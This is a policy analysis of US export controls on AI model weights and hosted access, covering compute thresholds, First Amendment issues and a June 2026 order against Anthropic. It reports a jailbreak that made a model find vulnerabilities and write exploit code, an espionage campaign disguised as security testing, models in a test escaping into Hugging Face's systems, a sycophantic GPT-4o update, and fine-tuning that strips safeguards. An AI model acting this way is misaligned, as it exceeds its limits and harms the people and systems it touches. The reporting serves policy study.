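The number of operations served as a proxy for ability, and BIS said it would consider better measures if they appeared. To show how to count, the rule works through a very simple model with *N* weights. Each piece of training data costs 2*N* operations to make a prediction and 4*N* to work out the corrections, so training on *D* pieces of data takes 6*ND* operations. Applied to a language model with 500 billion weights and 34 trillion word fragments of training text, the formula gives

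6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.4 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁶,

which is just over the line. The law firm Perkins Coie, in Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, put the threshold at roughly double the training of the most advanced models of the time. The entry was therefore aimed at the next generation.

The rule also addressed an obvious way to keep the count low, which was to have a large model write the training data for a smaller one. If more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the other model's weights were unpublished, the developer also had to add the operations used to train it.

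The rule required a licence to export controlled weights to any destination. BIS would normally refuse applications for companies based outside the United States and 18 allied places, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Companies based in those places could store the weights in most of the world without a licence if the data centre met strict security conditions. The rule also covered closed models that foreign companies had trained on chips subject to US controls. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) notes that few closed models would have fallen outside this provision, and expresses doubt that BIS could have enforced it abroad. The rule required no new licence for using a model over the internet, whereas the June 2026 order against Anthropic treated such access as an export.

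### Foreign employees

Because BIS classed weights as technology, revealing them to a foreign employee in California could have been a deemed export. The regulatory text, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), removed most of that burden by lifting the deemed-export requirement for "permanent regular employees" of companies based in the United States or the 18 allied places. A Chinese engineer with a permanent job at a San Francisco AI company could have worked on the weights without a licence, though a Chinese researcher on a three-month visit might have needed one.

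BIS had made a similar choice in 2022, when it left deemed exports out of its chip controls, but this time it added some vetting. Approved data centres outside the allied places had to run a programme to detect insider threats and deny unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China and certain other countries. This vetting was based on employment history, which is probably a better guide to loyalty than nationality.

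### Why the rule left open weights alone

When BIS exempted published weights from the entry, it cited the existing exclusion for published information, so it was partly restating the law. It also gave policy reasons. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged the best open-weight models less powerful than the best closed ones. It said open weights helped small research groups study safety and small companies build translation tools. BIS concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks "for now" and said the government would keep watching.

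The rule also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need, using the best published methods, to match the most capable published model. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a model weaker than one they could download. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* points out that this let the threshold rise as open-weight models improved.

A Chinese company could therefore have loosened an American control by publishing a strong model. Open-weight models are now only three to eight months behind closed ones, so the entry might have covered many closed models for less than a year. That makes sense if the aim is to stop theft of the best models, but the control could only have protected a lead.

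### When a private model grows out of a published one

Many developers start with a published model, train it further and keep the result private. The rule left these derived models uncontrolled unless the added training went above a limit. The limit was the higher of two figures: 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, or 25 percent of the operations needed to match the most capable published model. If *B* stands for that second number of operations, then

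limit = the larger of 2.5 × 10²⁵ and 0.25 × *B*.

The two figures are equal when *B* is 10²⁶. Until published models passed that point, the fixed figure applied.

Accounts of the test differ. Perkins Coie describes the 25 percent as a share of "total" training operations, while ArentFox Schiff describes it as a share of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model, which is closer to the rule's wording. The fixed figure is 2 × 10²⁵ in the rule's introduction but 2.5 × 10²⁵ in the legally binding control-list entry.

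The examples below assume that a developer starts from the most capable published model, that its training took exactly *B* operations, and that the developer keeps the new weights private:

| *B* | Added training | Limit | Controlled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 10²¹ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 4 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | No |
| 4 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | Yes |

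The same 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have brought a model under control early on, but not after published models had grown. The result in the last example depends on the wording. The new model's total is 5.2 × 10²⁶ operations, and a quarter of that is 1.3 × 10²⁶, so on Perkins Coie's reading the model would have stayed just outside the control.

The first example is an ordinary fine-tune. By the 6*ND* formula, 10²¹ operations are enough to train a model with 70 billion weights on about 2.4 billion word fragments, which is a lot of text for a specialist model. This is 1/25,000 of the lower figure of 2.5 × 10²⁵, so a developer could run a thousand such fine-tunes and use only 4 percent of the allowance.

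BIS intended this, because it wanted people to adapt open-weight models for useful purposes. But the test counts the operations someone has added, which reveals little about their purpose. It would treat fine-tuning a published model on medical notes the same as fine-tuning it on methods for growing pathogens. Training a model to stop refusing requests would also fall well below the limit. Although the number of operations is a reasonable guide to the general ability of a model built from scratch, it is poor at showing how dangerous a small change has made a model.

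### A rule that nobody enforced

Companies were supposed to comply with the Diffusion Rule from 15 May 2025. That month, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told its enforcement officials not to apply it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The rule stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS rescinded it through a rule mainly about remote access to chips. That rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), confirms that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced".

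There is therefore no record to show how 4E091 would have worked, whether developers would have counted operations honestly, or how many licences BIS would have granted. The exclusion for published information is in a different part of the regulations and did not depend on the Diffusion Rule.

### Encryption code and gun files

BIS can make exceptions to the published exclusion, and it has done so for two kinds of file.

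Until 1996 the State Department controlled most strong encryption software as a munition. The Commerce Department then took over and still required a licence to export it. The regulations treat encryption software like equipment because of its "functional capacity" rather than any information it contains. Putting encryption source code on a website counts as an export under BIS rules unless the poster takes adequate precautions against unauthorised transfer abroad.

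In January 2000, the government stopped requiring licenses for public source code. A developer could post it worldwide after emailing the authorities a copy or the web address. An October rule in the Federal Register (2000) extended this treatment to free programs compiled from such code. According to guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security, public source code is now outside the regulations once the developer has sent any required notice. Since 2021, only code that uses non-standard cryptography has required an email.

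The email gave the government a record of what existed and where to find it, but it did not let officials block anything, and developers did not have to wait for a reply. A similar rule for weights would take little effort, and officials could use the notices to identify models to test. If developers had to send the notice some weeks before publication, officials could test a model while there was still time to persuade the developer to hold it back.

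Gun files get stricter treatment. In 2013 the State Department told Defense Distributed, a Texas organisation, to take down its files for a 3D-printable pistol, which people had already downloaded about 100,000 times. After years of lawsuits, a 2020 rule moved responsibility for many such files to Commerce, and BIS wrote an exception into the exclusion for published material. A file for producing a firearm, or its frame or receiver, stays controlled even when posted on the public internet if it is ready to use in a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool.

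This shows that export law can still control a file after someone has posted it, though not that the control works. The government can penalise an American who uploads a pistol file without a licence, but it can do little about copies on foreign servers. BIS could write a similar exception for weights above some level of danger, but it would bind American developers and websites far more tightly than the Chinese companies that now publish the strongest open-weight models.

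### A file that works and a text that informs

Both exceptions depend on the difference between instructions a person reads and instructions a machine runs. A gunsmithing manual helps only a reader who understands it and has the skill to follow it. With a print file, the printer carries out the instructions and replaces much of the expertise the recipient would otherwise need, so governments have more reason to control the file than the manual.

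The difference can look absurd. In 1994 the State Department let Philip Karn, an engineer, export *Applied Cryptography*, a book with encryption source code printed in it, but required a licence for a disk containing the same code. A federal judge upheld the decision in 1996. Anyone who could type could have turned the book into the disk, but typing and correcting hundreds of lines takes time and some knowledge of programming, so the disk saved people effort.

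Weights are mostly on the working side of this line. A person could read all 235 billion numbers in a model without learning anything about anthrax, and could run the model without knowing what any of the numbers do. Standard software can load the file as it is, much as a printer can use a print file. Some researchers study weights directly to learn how models reason, but they are a small share of the people who download the weights.

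However, a print file produces a gun and an encryption program produces a scrambled message, while a language model produces explanations, which a reader must still understand and use. This difference may be why weights fit export categories so badly. BIS classified them as technology, which made them subject to the deemed-export rule, so it then had to exempt employees. If it had treated them like object code, which computers run and people seldom read, the deemed-export rule would not have applied.

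### Are weights speech?

The difference between working and informing also matters in constitutional law. The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and American courts are especially suspicious of rules that make people get permission before they publish.

The best precedents for developers come from the encryption disputes. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who had written an encryption program as a graduate student, challenged the licence requirement for posting its source code. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for him, two to one. It held that programmers use source code to express scientific ideas, and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on publication. The full court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but never issued a new one because the government had relaxed the rules. In a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, a different appeals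 court ruled in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, and that ruling still stands.

Supporters of protection can add that a language model outputs words. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that AI speech is speech rather than conduct, and that protecting it is clearly better than letting the government decide what AI may say. If people have a right to read an answer, a ban on the file that produces it starts to resemble a ban on a printing press. Developers also publish weights, as scientists publish data, so that others can check and extend their work.

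The encryption rulings, however, relied on the fact that people write and read source code, whereas nobody writes weights and hardly anyone reads them. The Bernstein panel expressly declined to decide whether object code was protected speech. Even the Junger court said that judges must consider what code does as well as what it expresses. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it, because the order was aimed at what the program did.

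In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court also upheld a ban on giving training or expert advice to designated foreign terrorist groups, even for peaceful purposes. But that ban applied to help given to a particular group, and a developer who posts weights for everyone is not working with anyone in particular. The closest case on publishing weapons knowledge is from 1979, when a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on it.

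Publishing weights probably deserves some First Amendment protection, but less than publishing an essay. A court that agreed would ask whether a restriction serves an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas, and whether it burdens more speech than necessary. The government can win under that standard, but it is much less likely to win if the court decides that the government is really objecting to the content of a model's output, such as political content. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

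### What a licence to publish would need

Vagle advises building First Amendment protections into any licensing system for weights, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. This is prudent, because a court could strike down one without them in the first lawsuit against it, perhaps after developers and officials had come to rely on the system.

*Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship, sets out the strictest version of those protections. A censor must decide quickly, and to keep a ban in place must go to court and prove the case there. The court must also rule promptly. In 2002 the Supreme Court excused licensing systems that apply regardless of content from some of these duties, but they still need clear standards and effective court review. It is uncertain which version would apply to weights, so meeting the stricter one would be safer.

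Ordinary export licensing falls well short of the safeguards needed for licensing publication. The Bernstein panel objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, no firm deadline and no real court supervision. The 2018 export-control statute still exempts BIS's decisions from the usual court review of government agencies, although a judge could hear a constitutional claim. BIS took an average of 62 days to process an application in 2025, roughly a quarter to two-thirds of the time by which the best closed models lead open ones. A presumption of refusal, like the one in the Diffusion Rule, would be very hard to defend if applied to publication.

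A system with a better chance would define the danger by tests that a developer can run before applying, such as whether a model gives novices substantial help with making a pathogen, and would ignore the opinions a model expresses. Officials would have a few weeks to object, and the developer could publish if they missed the deadline. If they objected, they would have to defend the decision before a judge, who may need to see classified evidence in private.

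The government would also have to show that the restriction would help. The Supreme Court, reviewing cable television rules in 1994, required evidence that the harm was real and that the rules would reduce it directly and materially. A ban on publishing an American model might fail that test if an equally capable Chinese model were already on Hugging Face. The government's case would be strongest for a model far more capable than any the public could already download.

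## The June 2026 order that treated access to a hosted model as an export

The United States has used export law to restrict AI models only once. For 18 days in June 2026, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign person could use two of its hosted models, whose weights the public could not download. Commerce had long licensed the release of drawings, source code and hands-on training, but here it applied the same law to people who typed questions and read the answers.

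### From launch to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both ran on the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. Anthropic made Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, available to the public and offered Mythos 5 only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

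At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could access either model. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes this as recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

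Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June, but only for Mythos 5. In a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, he exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he lifted the requirement for both models, and Fable 5 was back online worldwide the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

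For most of that period, Anthropic offered less than the order allowed:

| Date in 2026 | Who could have access without a special licence | What Anthropic offered |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anyone Anthropic chose | Fable to the public, Mythos to selected partners |
| 12 June | US citizens, permanent residents and companies | Neither model |
| 26 June | The same, plus foreign staff of Anthropic and listed organisations (Mythos only) | Mythos to approved US organisations |
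| 30 June | Anyone Anthropic chose | Fable to the public from 1 July, Mythos to approved US organisations |

### How serious the bypass was

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and used it to make Fable identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

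*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's account, as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. Sacks said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable, and that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. He said that Anthropic refused, and that the government issued the export order reluctantly, as a last resort. A senior official attributed the order to Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

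Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, which defenders do every day. When the company tried the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code. If those results are right, requiring a licence for Fable could not have kept this ability from foreigners.

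These were Anthropic's own tests, but the government offered little evidence to counter them. Lutnick gave no specific details of the danger in his letter, and Anthropic says officials had presented their evidence only verbally. The company also says that CAISI, the government's testing centre, later examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

The government had reason to worry about more than the reported flaws. Anthropic describes Mythos as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable was the same model underneath, so only its safeguards kept those abilities from the public. Anthropic also concedes that someone will probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. An official who saw outsiders get past the safeguards within days of launch might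 reasonably have feared that a broader bypass was close, although the public evidence shows only a narrow one.

Restricting access by nationality was a strange way to deal with the bypass, even if the bypass was dangerous. An American criminal could have used the same wording as a foreign spy, yet the order's text did not restrict Americans' access. The eventual fix applied to all users. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests and answers. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

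### The two provisions Lutnick cited

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal provisions Lutnick relied on. One, section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

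That provision is narrower than the order, which also covered a Norwegian nurse. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence. But they know of no precedent for using those grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever the country or purpose. Commerce could answer that Anthropic couldn't tell the nurse from an intelligence officer posing as one, but the officer could also have posed as an American.

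The other provision, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, comes from the 2018 export-control statute. It allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and it isn't tied to particular countries. Its weak point is the word "technology", which in export law must be necessary for some item, and Lutnick didn't name one. Commerce had once listed model weights as technology, in the entry it never enforced, but had never treated a whole model that way.

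*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, suggests that Anthropic might have been able to rely on the exclusion for published software. That defence looks weak because millions of people could use Fable, but none of them could obtain a copy or pass one on.

### Whether a prompt and a reply release the model

Even if Fable was controlled technology, Commerce still had to show that using it counted as an export. For a foreign user inside the United States, that requires a release, and an inspection is a release only if it reveals the technology. A Fable user sends text over the internet and gets text back, but never sees the weights, architecture or source code. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that even seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release.

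Sending technology to a user in Paris is an ordinary export, so Commerce did not need the deemed-export rule. But the provider kept the weights on its servers and sent only the model's reply to France.

BIS's record on cloud software also favours the critics. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions for years, and they were still on BIS's website in June 2026. An agency can change its position, and a program that answers engineering questions is different from an online spreadsheet, but a company would normally expect to hear about such a change before a letter shut down its product.

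Commerce's best reply is that access allows distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has often warned that foreign laboratories, including China's DeepSeek, copy its models' abilities this way. If enough answers can reproduce much of what a model does, access transfers part of the technology even though the user never receives the weights.

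The Harvard Law Review essay responds with a comparison to object code. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it with enough work. If that possibility does not make sharing a program a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chat session one. Distillation also takes many queries, so limits on heavy or suspicious use would address it more directly than a ban on even one question from a foreign student.

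Commerce had the clearest legal basis for restricting Anthropic's foreign engineers, but also the most reason to leave them alone. They can work directly with the model's weights, and showing weights to a foreign engineer is probably a release. Rozenshtein pointed out that restricting these engineers might shut out some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards. Lutnick exempted them for Mythos in his second letter, two weeks after the first.

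### When the answer is the controlled technology

Another theory is that the controlled technology may be the model's answer, which avoids the question of whether the user receives the model. Suppose an engineer abroad describes a brittle batch of carbon fibre to a hosted model, and the model works out the oven temperatures needed to make a controlled grade. An American engineer who emailed those temperatures would need a licence if the destination required one. The information is just as useful when it comes from a model, and the reply reveals it to the recipient.

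Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing law already covers such answers. It describes tests by the Law Reform Institute, which worked with a specialist in the State Department's arms rules. The testers asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions, without jailbreaks. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled arms data in at least one category of weapon or equipment. The testers did not build anything to check the answers, so the results show that models can produce plausible technical data, but not that a weapons engineer could rely on it.

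Under this theory, the company that runs the model is the exporter because it decides who gets access. Civil liability for export violations does not depend on fault, so a company might be liable even if a user tricked its model into answering.

The exclusion for published information will cover many answers, because models learn largely from public text. But a model can combine scattered facts into a working procedure that nobody has published, and giving it to one person in a private reply does not count as publishing it. The State Department's arms rules have a narrower exclusion, so they might still control an answer that the Commerce Department's rules exclude.

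Compliance would be very hard. An expert may need hours to decide whether one technical document is controlled, and the result depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can misstate. Blocking every answer near a controlled subject would make a model useless for much ordinary engineering. For its own staff, a developer can more practically use a technology control plan, under which it logs what employees ask internal models and limits who may use them.

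The theory gives Commerce its best argument about what a user receives, but it is a poor defence of this order. Rozenshtein thinks officials were clearly worried about answers that could help with cyberattacks, and that the regulations arguably cover such answers. But Lutnick named the models that required a licence without specifying any kind of answer. A ban on all foreign use covers recipes and homework as well as exploit code. To justify the ban on these grounds, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate exploit code from harmless answers, which was the point in dispute.

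### Commerce's case for acting anyway

Commerce could argue that it used its existing powers to respond to an urgent risk. An is-informed letter takes effect immediately, while a new rule can take months to write. Officials could also withdraw the letter quickly, and did so within three weeks.

There was also a real technical lead to protect, because foreign attackers could not download a substitute for Mythos that summer. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes British and American government tests of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot announced in July. In 41 tasks based on flaws in a widely used piece of software, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of break-in. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards switched off for the test, succeeded in about 20 of the 41.

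Urgency explains why Commerce used a letter better than it justifies such a broad restriction. Commerce has regularly used such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese customers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes, but not to cut off all foreigners. Such letters also avoid much of the scrutiny given to licence applications. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no other department had reviewed the order and that none had needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Members of both parties asked why BIS was not writing general rules instead.

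The lack of review matters more because the government was already in conflict with the company. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities. This doesn't prove that the order was a punishment, but the suspicion would be easier to dismiss if the government had applied a public standard to every developer.

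Commerce could have acted in a more orderly way under the same regulations. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list, which BIS could use to publish the technical features that make a model worrying, so that every developer would know which models were covered. Sanctions law looks less promising. The Treasury already bars some cloud services to Russia, but the emergency-powers statute behind those sanctions forbids controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

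### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its legal software on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use the model and that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export-control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that the models' answers were informational materials.

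The company dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so no judge ruled on any of this. One of the company's lawyers, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), said every company building on American AI still faced "the same threat of arbitrary disruption". Kessler seemed to agree that the government had the power to disrupt access, but not that its use would be arbitrary. He told the committee that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit the spread of their models if they did not cooperate with the government's voluntary testing scheme.

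Congress could settle part of the question by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items as well as their export. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, five months before the order (Crowell & Moring, 2026). Two Republican and two Democratic senators had already introduced a companion bill (US Congress, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). The House bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, and The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* lists Senate passage as pending. The Senate appears not to have voted by early December 2026.

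Critics of the order treat the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this power in June. The bill is modest evidence of that, since only one chamber has passed it and legislators sometimes write a bill to clarify an existing power rather than to create a new one. Under the bill, BIS could regulate remote access to an item under its jurisdiction, but it would still have to establish that a model is such an item.

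BIS's rule of 19 November 2026 deals with remote access to computing power. Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from getting round chip controls by using data centres in third countries. The rule requires a licence to ship chips to those data centres, so BIS did not have to call each remote session an export. It remains as uncertain as it was in June whether a foreigner who sends a prompt to an American model receives an export.

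### Sorting users by nationality

Anthropic could obey the order within hours because people used the models through services it could switch off. Users had no copies of the models to run themselves. The Commerce Department needed only one company's cooperation, and the department could check compliance by trying to log in.

The part of the order that came from deemed-export law failed at once. A laboratory can check an engineer's passport before showing them technical drawings. But an online service might know a customer's email address, payment card and rough location, none of which can distinguish an American in Houston from the Indian student next door. Users can also falsify their location.

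Such screening may still be possible. Anthropic said it could not do it in real time, but it had no notice. With several months to prepare, a provider could demand identity documents, as banks do, though it would lose many customers and have to store copies of the remaining customers' passports. Even then, an American could lend an account to a foreign friend or pass on the answers.

Commerce found a workable test only when it stopped using nationality. The 26 June letter allowed foreign employees of the listed organisations to use Mythos alongside their American colleagues. Officials had to judge only a limited number of organisations, each of which already knew who its staff were. This approach is closer to registering a laboratory than to licensing a person, and it suits a powerful model with few users much better than a product for the general public.

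The shutdown also gave foreign customers a reason to avoid hosted American models. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and government bodies in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. They advise those countries to negotiate guarantees of access and to keep open-weight models as a hedge. Commerce cannot cut off access to a downloaded model by sending its developer a letter.

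## Which assumptions fail when the holder can be copied and retrained

The controls on people depend on six assumptions about who holds dangerous know-how and where it comes from. Some are false for an open-weight model but still true for the people who use it, so each assumption needs a separate answer for the model and for its users.

### One identifiable person with a nationality

Deemed-export licences, British vetting of foreign students and the FBI check on pathogen workers all begin with a named person. An official looks up that person's citizenship or criminal record and decides whether to approve them. A copy of a model has no citizenship or criminal record, and an official can't work out who is running it from its developer's home country.

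It is also hard to say what would count as one holder. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) found about 2,700 models on Hugging Face derived from four small open-weight models. Each retrained version has its own weights and may answer the same question differently. A regulator could recognise an exact copy of a file by its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents, but the code changes if anyone alters a single weight.

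A developer who publishes weights doesn't know who uses them or what nationality those users have. A deemed-export rule depends on nationality, so it couldn't be applied here even if the law did not exclude published weights. Checks on names can still work where people have to identify themselves for another reason, such as to rent a server or order a bacterial strain.

### Few holders and slow teaching

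Controls on training and travel assume that know-how spreads from person to person. The science centres of the 1990s could pay former Soviet weapons scientists to stay in their home countries because their number was limited. BIS can take two months over a licence application partly because a foreign engineer needs much longer to learn the work.

Copying a model takes hours. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is about 1.56 terabytes, according to Forkast, so downloading it over a one-gigabit connection takes about three and a half hours. The copy can do everything the original can, whereas a human expert who trains a successor passes on only part of a skill. An expert can also advise only a limited number of clients at a time, but someone with enough hardware can run many copies of a model at once.

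The number of holders is also much larger. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, gets more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face alone. At that rate, a little over two hours of downloads outnumber the 8,902 people who had permission to work with select agents in the United States at the end of 2024. Each download doesn't represent a different person, and many probably come from automated systems that fetch the same file repeatedly. But even if only one in a hundred represented a new user, there would be too many for any licensing office to process.

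Users still need time to understand a good answer and carry it out. Whether a model can supply the hands-on knowledge that text leaves out is a separate question. A state that can no longer limit the number of sources of dangerous expertise may therefore still benefit from a shortage of people able to use it.

### Watching the holder and withdrawing access

Technology control plans and the nuclear reliability programme both depend on a continuing relationship with the holder, so that someone can notice a problem and cut off access.

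The provider of a hosted model can monitor how people use it. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it believes the Chinese state sponsored, using its coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how the operators disguised the operation as defensive security testing, after which the agent carried out an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The model's safeguards had failed, but Anthropic could still see the activity on its service. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, the victims might have noticed the intrusions, but no AI company would have had a record of them.

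Developers can also withdraw a version of a hosted model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI cannot withdraw.

The largest open-weight models are a partial exception, because few people own a machine that can run them. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, about twelve times as many as the 235-billion-weight Qwen model. The compatible machine listed on a Dell page for Kimi K3 is a server with Nvidia B300 data-centre chips. Most people who want to use such a model will have to rent a server or pay a company to host it. That company can keep logs and close accounts, much as Anthropic can.

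The hardware restricts where people can run the model more than who can afford to use it. Using each developer's advertised rates, AISI calculated that one long attempt at a simulated network attack would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro. A user banned by one hosting company can try another, possibly in a country where hosts don't ask who their customers are. A well-funded group can buy the server. Smaller models, including most of those in the fine-tuning experiments described below, don't need a data centre.

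Controls on people are imperfect too. Nobody could withdraw what John Roth's students had learned, and for years Commerce seldom checked whether licence holders kept to their conditions. But officials could take away a person's entry card, files and materials, and a former expert who starts work for a foreign laboratory leaves traces such as flights and salary payments. A private copy of a model leaves far fewer traces, and the state cannot take back the model's files.

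### Fear of punishment

Prison sentences, fines and the loss of a certificate deter people because people have something to lose. A model has no liberty or career. A court could order someone to delete one copy, but that would not change how the other copies behave.

An accident at OpenAI in July 2026 illustrates the difference. The company was testing several of its most capable models with reduced safeguards, in what it believed was an isolated environment. The models obtained credentials, found an unknown software flaw and got into the live systems of Hugging Face. Much of the press wrote that the models had "gone rogue", but Woodward and Rogoyski argue that they were pursuing their assigned task and that the operators had not reliably enforced any limits. A human security tester given the same task would have known that breaking into another company's computers is a crime.

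The people who use a model are still subject to criminal law. Building a biological weapon is illegal whether the instructions come from a colleague, a textbook or a model. Bengio and colleagues point out that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove a model's safeguards. For most of the population, deterrence probably works about as well as it did before.

The threat of punishment is likely to work less well on the few people who are already looking for help. Someone who needs a microbiologist has to approach one, and the microbiologist may refuse or call the police. Vetting programmes rely heavily on such reports. In the Bangor and Ivins cases, people knew something alarming, but the warnings went nowhere. Someone who consults a private copy of a model has one less potential witness. Penalties deter people only if they expect to be caught, so the same penalty may now deter less.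 Foreign government hackers, such as the group that Anthropic detected, already had little reason to fear an American court.

### How long a screening result stays true

Because people change, officials repeat their checks every few years, and the strictest programmes add daily supervision. But the change is usually gradual, so last year's interview is still some guide to what the person is like today.

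An unaltered copy of a model is more stable than a person. Its weights stay the same, so a test repeated under the same conditions five years later should give much the same results. But anyone who has the weights can alter them, and the earlier results then no longer describe the model that person is using. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that a safety evaluation applies only to the particular version tested. Derivatives that would have failed can circulate without anyone evaluating them. Personnel vetting has never faced this problem, because a technician who passes an interview cannot then be copied and altered into many versions with different characters.

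*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most systematic evidence on deliberate changes. It tried nine forms of tampering, most of which involved further training, on each of 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. For each combination of model and tampering method, it tested up to 40 settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers while lowering the model's score on a general exam by no more than a tenth. A separate program scored the answers from 0 to 1, based on how far the model complied with a dangerous request and how specific and convincing its answer was.

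All 21 models ended above 0.74 under at least one method. Among those with 7 to 8 billion weights and no special defences, the worst scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. Some models already scored high before any method was applied. One version of Mistral's 7-billion-weight model started at 0.64, so its original safety training cannot have had much effect.

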